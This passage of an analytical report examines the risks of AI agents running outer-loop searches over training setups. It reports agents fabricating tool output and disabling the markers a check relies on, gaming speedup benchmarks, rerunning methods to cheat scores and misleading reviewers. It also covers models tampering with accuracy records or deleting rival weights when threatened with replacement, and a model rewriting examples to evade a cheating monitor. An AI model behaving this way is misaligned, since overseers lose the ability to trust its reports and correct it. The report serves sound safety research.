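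The experiment should also vary how long a model has to wait for the final result, from minutes to days. If Singh and colleagues' explanation extends to language models, searches will put more weight on the substitute as the wait gets longer. If excess pursuit stayed near zero even then, Pope's view would gain support, because that would mean models can learn from a substitute without adopting it as a goal. If excess pursuit rose with the wait, outer loops would pose the greatest risk on long projects, where developers have the most to gain from a search for better rewards.

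Such a study would take a lot of compute because it needs many independent searches. Asking one finished model 10,000 questions would measure that model's behavior precisely, but would give only one observation of what a search produces.

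## What changes when AI agents run the search

In the simulations of evolved rewards, the outer loop was a simple program that compared numbers, with no understanding of the task and no tendencies of its own. An AI agent that designs training runs can read its instructions, inspect the code that computes the score and predict some effects of a change before trying it. It may also have learned goals or bad habits in its own training.

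An outer loop relies on a measurement, so an agent can raise the score without giving developers what they wanted. Natural selection could not be deceived like this because it did not rely on a measurement.

### Gaming the score

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses coding agents that rewrite their own code. The agents' language model sometimes fabricated tool use, for example by writing what looked like test results without running any tests. The researchers asked the system to reduce these fabrications. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) explains that the researchers' software put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the model had imitated a tool's output.

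One agent reduced the fabrications somewhat without cheating. Another got a high score after its code stopped producing the markers, so the check found nothing even though the problem remained. According to Sakana AI, the researchers had explicitly told the system to leave the markers alone. They had also hidden the check's code from the agents, which gamed the check more often when the code was not hidden.

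It isn't clear that the agent intended to defeat the check. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which a programmer might make just to tidy up. The outer loop would have kept the change whatever the agent intended, because the score was its only input. This was a single case study, so it doesn't show how often such changes occur.

Srikanth and colleagues measured how often their agents' speedups were false. After their system, which the company Weco calls AIDE², had rewritten its research agent, they tested several versions of the agent on a kind of task that had not been used in the selection. The agents had to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a chip, and could see only how fast their kernels ran in isolation. The researchers later timed each kernel again inside the code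 that trains a real model. They counted a speedup as false if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed during training or lost more than half of its speedup there.

| Version of the agent | False speedups |
|---|---|
| Starting version | 55% |
| After 47 steps of the search | 39% |
| Final version, from step 85 | 32% |
| Built by Weco's engineers | 39% |

Gaming therefore became less common, although the search never selected against it. One possible reason is that every coding prompt the final version gives its language model includes a reminder that hidden data will determine the score. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites were responsible. The test covered only 38 kernel-model combinations, so the final version's lead over the engineers' agent amounts to about three. The definition of gaming also doesn't depend on intent, so it would include a kernel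 that an agent tuned too narrowly in good faith.

The final version also repaired a broken scorer. On one task, a single failed test crashed the hidden evaluation for all the others, and the agent's code included a small patch that prevented this. An agent that can make such a repair may also be able to corrupt a scorer. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system could have exploited the fault but fixed it instead. However, the patch probably raised the agent's grade too, so a drive for higher scores would be enough to explain the repair.

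*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* similarly compares visible scores with performance on held-back tasks, in thousands of runs with three frontier models. It describes gaming as a central failure of systems that improve code by repeated testing.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) looked for cheating in an outer loop that trained language models. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and searched for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from a separate evaluator. Claude also checked the code before each run and reviewed the agents' reasoning and actions afterwards.

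This review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, as the agents in InnovationEval had done. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

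A rate of 2.4% matters more in a search than it would elsewhere, because a search keeps the best result. Each search scored roughly 150 methods. If every method were equally likely to involve cheating, the chance of at least one cheat in a search would be:

1 − (1 − 0.024)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

Only one cheat, a lucky rerun, reached the top three in its search, and none became a method the researchers reported. The true rate may be higher than 2.4%, because the reviewer was the same model as the agents and may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

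### Tampering during training

The models that an outer loop trains may also interfere with its measurements. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained eight language models on ordinary programming problems, with rewards for code that worked. They also added background to each model's instructions, without suggesting that the model act on it. In one scenario, a file recorded the model's accuracy, and the company might abandon the model if its results were poor. In another, a developer feared that a rival model would make all his work worthless. The researchers then checked whether the model slipped harmful code into its answers, for example to raise its recorded accuracy or delete the rival's weights.

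Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, wrote harmful code in 74.4% of training runs, averaged over ten kinds of harm. The researchers ran each of 36 backgrounds three times. Rates for the other seven models ranged from 3.3% to 29.2%. The two models with the lowest rates reason before they answer, and they mostly concentrated on the programming problem and ignored the background.

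A run counted as risky if harmful code appeared even once. If each answer is harmful with probability p, the chance that a run of n answers contains at least one harmful answer is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one answer in 1,000 were harmful and each run had 2,000 answers (both invented numbers), a run would have an 86% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. So the 74.4% figure doesn't mean that three answers in four were harmful. Llama also wrote harmful code in every run when instructed to, so it may just tend to act on whatever a prompt mentions, which would be a different problem from a desire to survive.

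Models that explored files on their own were more susceptible. Zhang and colleagues moved the background into a file called important_msg.txt, next to the file with the programming problem. The rates for the same two reasoning models rose from 3.3% to 84.2% and from 5.8% to 69.2%. The file's name draws attention, but an agent running a search also reads many files, including some that reveal how its developers will judge the results.

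Another experiment resembled population-based training. Three copies of Llama trained at the same time, and each learned that only the most accurate would go on to the next stage. All three altered the recorded accuracies in some of the ten repetitions, which animals could never do because there was no record to falsify. The copy that started in the lead did so least often.

None of these models ran a search, and the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke harm. The results show that even small models can respond to information about how developers will choose among them, but provide little evidence about how a capable agent would behave if it were in charge of training.

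### Flaws that pass from one generation to the next

In June 2026, Anthropic warned that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. The company also said that well-aligned models might instead find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they find none.

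A simple formula covers both cases. Let r be the rate of some flaw today, and let k be the factor by which one generation changes it, after new flaws and repairs:

rate after n generations = r × kⁿ

If the flaw appears in 0.1% of cases and k is 1.5, the rate reaches 5.8% after ten generations. If k is 0.7, it falls to about 0.003%. In reality, k would change over time, especially if flaws became harder to detect.

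#### Through code

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one agent carried out tasks and another could rewrite both the first agent and its own rewriting method. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks that involved websites with self-signed security certificates. Programs use certificates to check that they have reached the right site, and they normally reject self-signed ones. The rewriting agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip this check, so the flaw outlasted the tasks that caused it.

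Later generations inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks. They kept doing so after further evolution on a clean benchmark, presumably because skipping the check did not lower their scores.

#### Through training data

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and this text can carry traits that no reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a well-known demonstration of this by Cloud and colleagues (2025). Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded everything except the numbers and trained a "student" model on them. After this training, the student was more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal. They found that the preference carried over only if teacher and student started from the same base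 model.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the model's weights alone and training a small addition to them, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the size of the addition and on the opening instructions. One student named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time with the opening instructions used in training, but only 12.9% without them.

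This makes an accidental spread of traits less likely, but a search over training settings could still cause it. A preference for eagles hardly passed to the student with a small LoRA adapter but passed strongly with one eight times as large. A developer who lets an outer loop tune the adapter's size for accuracy would have no reason to expect this side effect.

More serious flaws can also spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misaligned teacher models passed their misalignment to student models through training, including training on answers to mathematics problems. The kind of misalignment depended mainly on the teacher, while the data affected how much the student acquired. Aligned teachers also brought misaligned models back to nearly their original level of alignment with every training method in the study, perhaps because the models had received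 extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them.

#### Through repair

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that k could be below one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one contained about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of ten kinds of bad behavior. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

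The agent had been trying to raise the score on this same audit, so 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. In their main experiments with smaller models, the agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But those researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of many attempts.

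The agents could try so many methods because each one took only half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make testing for them slow and expensive. Even if agents were good at fixing these failures, the fixes could then fall behind capabilities, because capabilities are easier to measure and would improve faster.

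### Errors that reviewers miss

Repair also requires knowing whether it has worked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), four researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute, argue that automated research could lead people to believe a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

Capabilities researchers can measure a model's skill, change the training and measure again. Alignment researchers cannot safely give a possibly misaligned model the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal about the model they care about. Bowkis and colleagues call making this judgment a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task". It has no clear standard of success, and human judgment about it is systematically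 flawed.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes on such tasks to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training agents on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py, which would reveal to a model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to check, and may come to rely on arguments that people can't follow.

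The problem would worsen if agents began to design the alignment measures that other agents optimize. In an outer loop, an agent would then write the outer criterion, and any flaw in it would affect all the work that relied on it.

Some of these errors are already common on hard tasks. When Claude Opus 4.7 received coding problems with no solution, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on such problems in 29% of samples. People can catch these cases fairly easily because they know the problems are impossible.

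Even correct studies can mislead people who combine them carelessly. Suppose that a model is as likely as not to be hiding its real goals, and that ten studies all give reassuring results. If the model is hiding its goals, each study had a 50% chance of missing this. If it isn't, every study was certain to be reassuring. With independent studies, the probability that the model is hiding its goals falls to:

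(1/2)¹⁰ ÷ (1 + (1/2)¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption and would have been reassuring regardless of the truth. The probability is then about 9%, roughly 90 times as high. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues expect studies by AI agents to be linked in many such ways, because the agents share weights, training data and methods.

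Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly to avoid this criticism. They judged whether a method worked by benchmarks rather than by anyone's general impression. But someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks cover the failures that matter, and there are no benchmarks for failures that nobody has discovered.

Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms", because building the AI that takes over this research would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right. Conitzer still considers automated alignment research better than nothing if companies pursue recursive self-improvement anyway.

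### Alignment methods on new designs

Pope predicted that most alignment methods would keep working when the training recipe changes, and some evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues took methods their agents had found on small models and applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains on held-out tests carried over for all ten kinds of bad behavior. But a change in size is one of the mildest changes a search can make.

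Zhang and colleagues got less consistent results across models. They trained three models to refuse harmful requests and then repeated their tampering experiments. Tampering became much less common in two Qwen models but hardly changed in Llama. The models differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but a method that works for one model may not work for another.

#### Reasoning without readable text

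New architectures could have a greater effect on the monitoring of written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that a readable chain of thought gives developers a valuable but fragile way to learn what a model intends. Current architectures can do only limited computation before producing each token, so on hard problems they have to use the text as working memory. A complicated plan is therefore likely to leave traces in the text.

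Some architectures do not have this limit. In 2024, Hao and other researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, described Coconut, a method in which a model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of turning it into a word. The model can then reason for several steps without writing anything. Coconut did better than written reasoning on a logic task that required planning, but worse on school mathematics.

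In Pope's proposed test, chain-of-thought monitoring would lose all its effect with such a model, because there would be nothing to read. This case is close to the exception Pope made for methods that depend on a network's internal structure. But developers rely heavily on written reasoning. It helped expose the cheating that Chen and colleagues found, and Bowkis and colleagues note that current models are often easy to catch because they state their intentions.

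An outer loop could remove the safeguard of readable reasoning without anyone intending it. Coconut reasons in fewer steps than a model that writes out its reasoning, so a search for the most accurate model at a given amount of compute might well select it for some tasks. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how readable a model's reasoning will be when they choose architectures and training methods. A search will do this only if its selection criterion includes readability.

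#### Layers that agents write

People can read the code layers that doubleAI's agent adds to a network, but most alignment methods work by training weights, and gradient descent can't rewrite code. If a code layer contributed to bad behavior, training on human feedback could teach the rest of the network to rely on it less, but the layer would stay the same, and later training could teach the network to use it again. doubleAI's reported results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether this happens.

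Being able to read code also doesn't guarantee understanding it. Srikanth and colleagues found their improved agents complex and hard to interpret, and could not tell which parts improved performance and which were useless remains of earlier rewrites. A search that ignores complexity doesn't favor simpler designs. The training methods in Chen and colleagues' study also became more complicated as each search went on, although at any given stage the more complicated methods did not reliably score better.

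Conitzer considers a more extreme possibility, that AI systems come to think in concepts people can't grasp. Asking people for feedback would then be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. This would undermine reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the methods on Pope's list. Nobody knows whether automated search would lead to such systems, and Conitzer doubts that researchers have given the question much thought.

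### Proposals that are not random

When an AI agent runs the search, its proposals already reflect its knowledge and tendencies. In biological evolution, mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs, and adaptation comes from selection. In Srikanth and colleagues' system, selection supplied about 36 bits of information over the whole run. The accepted rewrites included new search strategies and ways of managing memory, and nearly all of that detail came from the agent.

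An AI agent can be a much better designer than evolution. Developers can tell it what the score is supposed to measure, and it can point out when the score doesn't measure that. They can also ask for things that no benchmark covers, such as a method people can understand. Unlike evolution, an agent can read a description of the goal and pass it on to the model it trains.

But the agent's proposals are selected only for their effect on the score, so a bias that doesn't lower the score can enter the training setup along with the improvements. In evolution, changes that don't affect fitness are random and partly cancel out. After 100 random steps of equal size, forward or back, a trait will typically be about 10 steps from where it started. An agent with a consistent bias could move the trait up to 100 steps in one direction. None of these experiments found an agent deliberately steering its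 successors toward its own goals, but a bias could build up this way even if the agent didn't know it had one.

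## Using safety tests to choose between training setups

One way to stop a search from sacrificing safety for capability is to include safety tests in the outer criterion, so that the search discards setups that produce badly behaved models. This works if passing the tests is still good evidence of safety after the search has used them, which depends on how the search uses the results.

### Validating against a detector

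*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) distinguishes two uses of a detector, meaning any test that separates aligned models from misaligned ones fairly well. Developers can train against the detector by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model fails. Gradient descent then searches for nearby weights that pass, and the resulting model may have the same bad goals but no longer show them. Developers can instead leave the detector out of training, run it at the end and discard any model that fails.

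MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Both test for this by asking people to translate a single sentence. Alice stops strangers and asks them without warning, so the first one to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts the question on a poster, and the first person to walk past looks up the answer.

Suppose that half of all candidate models are misaligned, and that the detector passes 10% of those and 90% of the aligned ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 misaligned and 450 aligned models pass, so 10% of the passing models are misaligned. In general:

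misaligned share of passing models = m × a ÷ (m × a + (1 − m) × b)

Here m is the misaligned share of all candidates, a is the pass rate of misaligned models and b is the pass rate of aligned ones. If a developer discards each failed model and draws a new one independently, m, a and b stay the same. The first model to pass therefore has a 10% chance of being misaligned, however many failed before it. If the developer instead trains against the detector until every misaligned model passes, a becomes 1 and that chance rises to 53%.

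Validation can't make up for bad candidates or a weak test. In MacDermott's example, 90% of candidates are misaligned and the detector is right 90% of the time, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. MacDermott also concedes that if only 1% of candidates were aligned, and they were only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passed would have a 2% chance of being aligned.

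A reader of the post objected that real candidates are not independent draws. Alignment may be easy, so that most ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. Suppose developers think the share of aligned candidates is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. On average, half the candidates are still misaligned, and if the first model passes, it still has a 10% chance of being misaligned. But if three models fail before one passes, that chance rises to 48%, because the failures suggest that alignment is hard. A developer who always keeps going until a model passes will end up with a misaligned one about 26% of the time.

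### Searches that learn from failures

Most outer loops use earlier results to choose what to try next, and this can change the detector's pass rates. Suppose a search gradually finds setups whose misaligned models pass 60% of the time instead of 10%, while aligned models still pass 90%. The misaligned share of passing models then rises from 10% to 40%. The developers would see only that more models were passing, as they would if the search had made models safer.

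MacDermott accepts that real validation works this way, since researchers learn from earlier scores and try to get the highest score they can. He still thinks it is much closer to random redrawing than to gradient descent, and notes that overfitting to validation data has been a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. That evidence comes mostly from measures such as image-recognition accuracy, where a model has no goals to hide. It also comes from searches run by people or simple programs, whereas an AI agent can read why a model failed and choose its next change to address the cause.

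In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described an experiment that shows how much such feedback might help. The company uses an automated monitor to look for cheating during reinforcement learning. It asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught so that they would be harder to detect. With one attempt per example, detection rates fell, but the monitor still caught every kind of cheating often enough to flag it as a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds of five attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% dropped below that level.

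Anthropic does not train against the monitor, so it considers the second condition unrealistic. Some of the difference may also come from having 50 attempts instead of one. But an outer loop that gave its agent the monitor's comments after every run would provide similar feedback.

#### When learning from the test is worth it

A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that the same feedback can make models safer. It writes the effect of a test in terms of odds:

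odds of alignment after passing = (b ÷ a) × odds of alignment before the test

If half of the candidates are aligned, the odds that a candidate is aligned are 1 to 1 before the test. Passing a held-back detector with b = 90% and a = 10% raises them to 9 to 1. Suppose instead that using the detector in training makes every model pass, which makes the detector useless as a test, but also raises the share of aligned models to 95%. The odds are then 19 to 1, so the developer is better off. However, the developer can no longer use the detector to tell whether the share rose to 95% or stayed at 50%.

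The reply also argues that simply redrawing wastes information. If several models from one recipe fail a good test, developers should drop that recipe instead of retrying it until a model happens to pass. Redrawing is also expensive when each attempt is a full training run, and few companies could afford to discard many.

The timing of a test also matters, because a weak model early in training may be unable to fool a test that a more capable one fools easily, just as some tests of character work on children but not on adults. The reply therefore suggests that developers may do better to select models early, before the models can hide anything.

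### Choosing the best of many

A search that keeps the highest-scoring model also tends to overestimate that model's safety, even if no model tries to deceive anyone. Suppose a model's score is its true safety plus an independent error, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 20 independent draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 1.87 × 1.41 ≈ 2.6. Since safety and error vary equally, each contributes half of this, or about 1.3.

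With 1,000 candidates, the winner's expected score is 4.6, of which 2.3 is safety and 2.3 is error. The larger search finds a safer model than the smaller one, but the winner's score also overstates its safety by more. On a second test with independent errors, the winner would average 2.3.

This result depends on large errors being very rare. Suppose instead that the test breaks for one model in 1,000 and adds 10 points to its score, perhaps because the model recognizes the test or because a crash counts as a pass. The last column shows the effect:

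| Candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true safety, normal errors | Winner's true safety if one test in 1,000 breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

In a search over 1,000 candidates, the test has a 63% chance of breaking at least once. If a model benefits from this, the developer almost always selects it. The search therefore produces a less safe model than a search over 20 candidates would.

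This is a simple case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general result for errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. If the errors are independent of the quality developers want and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as developers require higher scores, the expected quality of the selected candidates eventually falls back to the average of all candidates. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, requiring higher scores keeps raising the expected quality.

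*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives an earlier, intuitive explanation. A normally distributed quantity that is at least four standard deviations above average has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above. A very high total of quality and error is therefore more likely to come from fairly high quality and a fairly large error than from an extreme value of either alone. If the errors are heavy-tailed, one enormous error is the more likely explanation.

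Kwa and colleagues also examined two models that score text for use in reinforcement learning. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is encouraging, although one set of results was ambiguous. But a safety test that compares training setups, rather than scoring individual texts, might have a different pattern of errors, especially if the search can reach unusual architectures that the test wasn't designed for.

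The weakest assumption is that errors in the safety score are independent of actual safety. A deceptive model may be both less safe than average and better at earning a score it doesn't deserve, in which case the least safe models have the largest errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a mathematical case of this kind, in which maximizing the score minimizes the goal it is meant to measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimization goes from useful to useless to harmful as the errors' tails get heavier relative to the goal's.

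One partial solution is to set a pass mark and treat all scores above it equally. A model that gets an extreme score because the test is flawed then has no advantage over one that passes legitimately. However, the developer has to accept some candidates that are only moderately safe.

### The loop that developers already run

When human researchers test a model, change the training recipe and keep the version that behaves better, they are running an outer loop with a safety criterion. They are slower than an automated search and try fewer candidates, but they understand the tests and know what the tests are meant to show.

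Anthropic's risk update acknowledges that although the company does not train directly on its alignment audits or monitors, it acts on what they find, so the results influence training indirectly. The update warns that if developers often revise training to improve evaluation results, and have a lot of freedom in what they change, the effect could be similar to training on the evaluations.

To limit this, Anthropic separates its tests the way machine learning researchers separate data. Audits and monitoring form an outer layer that researchers do not repeatedly test fixes against. When this layer reveals a problem, they write a simple evaluation that reproduces it and use that to develop a fix. The data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the outer layer nor the evaluation. Anthropic also says it looks for the cause of a serious problem before changing the training.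 Its fix for blackmail by AI agents took several months, and it has not tried to fix some other issues, including whistleblowing, because it had not studied their causes well enough.

These practices make the loop less likely to learn the tests. They don't isolate the outer layer completely, because its findings determine which problems researchers work on, and later models face similar audits. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far, based on its automated behavioral audit. In September, Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall, but the company still released it. The audit therefore influences Anthropic's decisions, but a slightly worse result doesn't necessarily block a release.

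Accidents have also weakened the separation. Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes Anthropic's August disclosure that code for calculating rewards had sometimes received the model's chain of thought. This affected 5.1% of the reinforcement learning episodes used to train Mythos Preview and 2.7% of those for Fable 5. It could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, making monitoring less useful. More than once, Anthropic believed it had fixed almost all such leaks and then found others. Mowshowitz thinks the company dismisses concerns about Goodhart's law too easily, because developers who know what they will measure tend to optimize for it, even without training on it.

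The tests can also miss serious problems. After an investigation of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It then added evaluations for the behaviors involved. These should catch the same failures next time, but as developers use them to guide training, a good result becomes weaker evidence that a model is free of other kinds of failure.

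### ReSI, a search with a safety gate

An automated version of this loop appeared in October 2026. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, searched for ways to make language models refuse harmful requests, including requests that attackers had disguised. Each round has three stages:

1. Three automated attack methods try to get harmful answers from the current model, and the system saves the successful attacks.
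2. The system combines each set of attacks with different training methods and tests every combination in a short run. At most two combinations go on to the next stage.
3. It trains these at full scale, and if the result falls short, it adjusts the data or settings and tries again. OpenAI's GPT-4o chooses among the possible adjustments.

An update can replace the current model only if it passes a gate with three conditions:

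- attacks succeed less often than against the current model
- willingness to answer harmless requests is at most 3 percentage points below the original model's
- instruction-following is at most 3 percentage points below the original model's

Comparing each update with the original model stops losses from adding up. If each update could instead lose 3 points relative to the one before, three updates could lose 9. Among the updates that pass, the system picks the one with the largest safety gain. It stops when no update passes or after three rounds, and it can't change the gate.

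The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after the search. The search used requests from the training portion of WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. X-Teaming uses AI agents that plan an attack over several turns and adapt to the model's replies. X-Teaming was not used in training or selection.

| Model | Updates accepted | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | X-Teaming attacks that succeed |
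|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05% → 0.45% | 80.50% → 16.98% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.15% → 2.60% | 100% → 27.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15% → 0.70% | 98.74% → 37.74% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10% → 0.35% | 64.78% → 43.40% |

X-Teaming's average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Its success rate was 56.69% against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of the four leading models that Zheng and colleagues tested for comparison. These results are good evidence that the search did more than fit the attacks it used.

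Other results are less independent of the selection process. Zheng and colleagues disclose that some of the prompts they used for selection also appear in the final evaluation. In one round with the Qwen model, they preferred a version in which 4% of attacks using the H-CoT method succeeded over one in which 8% did, a difference of two attacks out of 50. The model's rate in the final evaluation was also 4%, but some of those prompts had helped to select it. GPT-4o judged the answers during selection and in the final tests, including X-Teaming, so any blind spot it has could affect both.

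The gate's samples are also small enough that a worse candidate can pass by chance. If the original model answers 48 of 50 harmless requests, a candidate needs 47 to pass. A candidate whose true rate is 86%, ten points below the original's score, would still pass about 7% of the time.

The gate also can't protect abilities it doesn't measure. Ministral's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 71.21% to 66.16%, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 73.40% to 70.10%. Neither test was part of the gate. Each comparison used a single run, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

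ReSI deals with a kind of safety failure that is relatively easy to detect, because a judge can usually tell from an answer whether the model gave harmful help. It doesn't show that a gate would work against a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

### Tests inside and outside the loop

The strongest reason to put safety tests inside the loop is that a search will otherwise trade safety for small gains in capability. In ReSI, the gate rejected a fully trained Qwen update because its instruction-following had fallen from 98% to 92%. The system continued training from that version and brought the score back to 96%. Ranking updates by safety alone would have given the search no signal to repair this loss, and the same is true of safety losses when a search ranks updates by capability alone. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that training toward imperfect measures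 of good behavior can help produce it, as the alignment of current language models in some important respects suggests.

But a developer also needs to know whether the search has made models safer or only better at passing the tests. In the earlier example, where 60% of misaligned models pass the detector used in the search, the developer could add a second detector that the search never uses. If the second detector passes 10% of misaligned models and 90% of aligned ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, only 7% of the models that pass both are misaligned. If the search also uses the second detector, and its pass rate for misaligned models rises to 60% as well, 31% of the models that pass both are misaligned.

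Developers can use the second detector and keep it useful if they run it only on finished candidates and return a single pass or fail, because each result then gives the search very little information. Each use still weakens the detector slightly, so developers who expect to run many searches need new detectors from time to time.

Keeping a test out of the search helps less if it has the same weaknesses as the tests the search uses. Two detectors that read a model's chain of thought may both fail if the search selects an architecture that reasons without text. Developers could measure this overlap by giving models known flaws, running a search against one detector, and checking how well the others find the flaws that remain. If the others get worse too, passing them adds little evidence beyond passing the detector the search used.

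## What oversight of outer loops would need

Testing models before release may not replace oversight of the search that produces them, because a flawed model could help run the next search before a release test finds the flaw. Companies search again for each new model, and they often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University. A company that runs one search, tests the result and stops could reasonably rely on the release test, since it may not matter how anyone arrived at the model's reward or learning rate if the model behaves well.

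### Testing the model and testing the search

A good final model is also weak evidence about the search itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the final system on tasks not used for selection, but only 22% ran the whole search at least twice and tested the results. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and human readers who checked a random sample found lower figures of 45% and 14%.

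These studies mostly concern capabilities, but repeated runs matter for safety too. Suppose one in five runs of a search produces a badly behaved model. A developer who runs the search once will get a good model 80% of the time and learn little about the next run. Even 13 good runs in a row would happen by luck about 5% of the time (0.8¹³).

A search can also appear to make progress when it makes none. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a search in which no proposal is better than the starting system and every score contains independent random error. The search accepts a proposal whenever it gets the highest score so far. The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting system, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and so on:

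expected number of accepted changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

Under this model, 99 proposals would yield 4.2 accepted changes, all worthless. Srikanth and colleagues' system accepted seven of 99 rewrites, which would be weak evidence of progress without their other tests. Real searches differ from this model because their errors are often correlated and many require a minimum gain before accepting a change.

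If the search rewrites its own way of making proposals, developers also need to tell whether the new version is better. Suppose an early version of the proposing agent improves model A by 0.1 points, and a later version improves model B by 0.8. The later version may be better, or B may have been easier to improve. Developers can't tell which by collecting more data from the same run. They have to start both versions from the same model with the same budget, which only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure did. In one of those four, the updated version added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Developers could use the same comparison for safety by checking which version produces better-behaved models.

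### A bonus for not asking questions

An invented case shows what oversight would have to catch. A company lets an AI agent adjust the reinforcement learning of a coding model. The agent ranks training setups by the share of benchmark problems the model solves. During training, a simulated user answers the model's questions, but the benchmark has no user, so each question there wastes a step. The agent proposes a new reward:

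reward = 1 if the program works + 0.2 if the model asked no questions

The benchmark score rises from 61% to 63.5%. Suppose that on unclear assignments, the model succeeds 85% of the time if it asks what the user wants and 70% of the time if it guesses. Under the old reward, asking earns 0.85 on average and guessing earns 0.70. The bonus raises the average reward for guessing to 0.90, so training teaches the model to guess. After release, it may guess wrong and delete files that a user needed, and the benchmark score doesn't reflect this risk.

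### A record of the search

A developer needs a record of what a search may change and which score guides it, with an entry for every accepted change. For the bonus, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part of the setup | Reward |
| Change | Bonus of 0.2 if the model asks no questions |
| Agent's reason | Questions use up steps |
| Score that decided | Share of benchmark problems solved |
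| Before and after | 61% → 63.5% |
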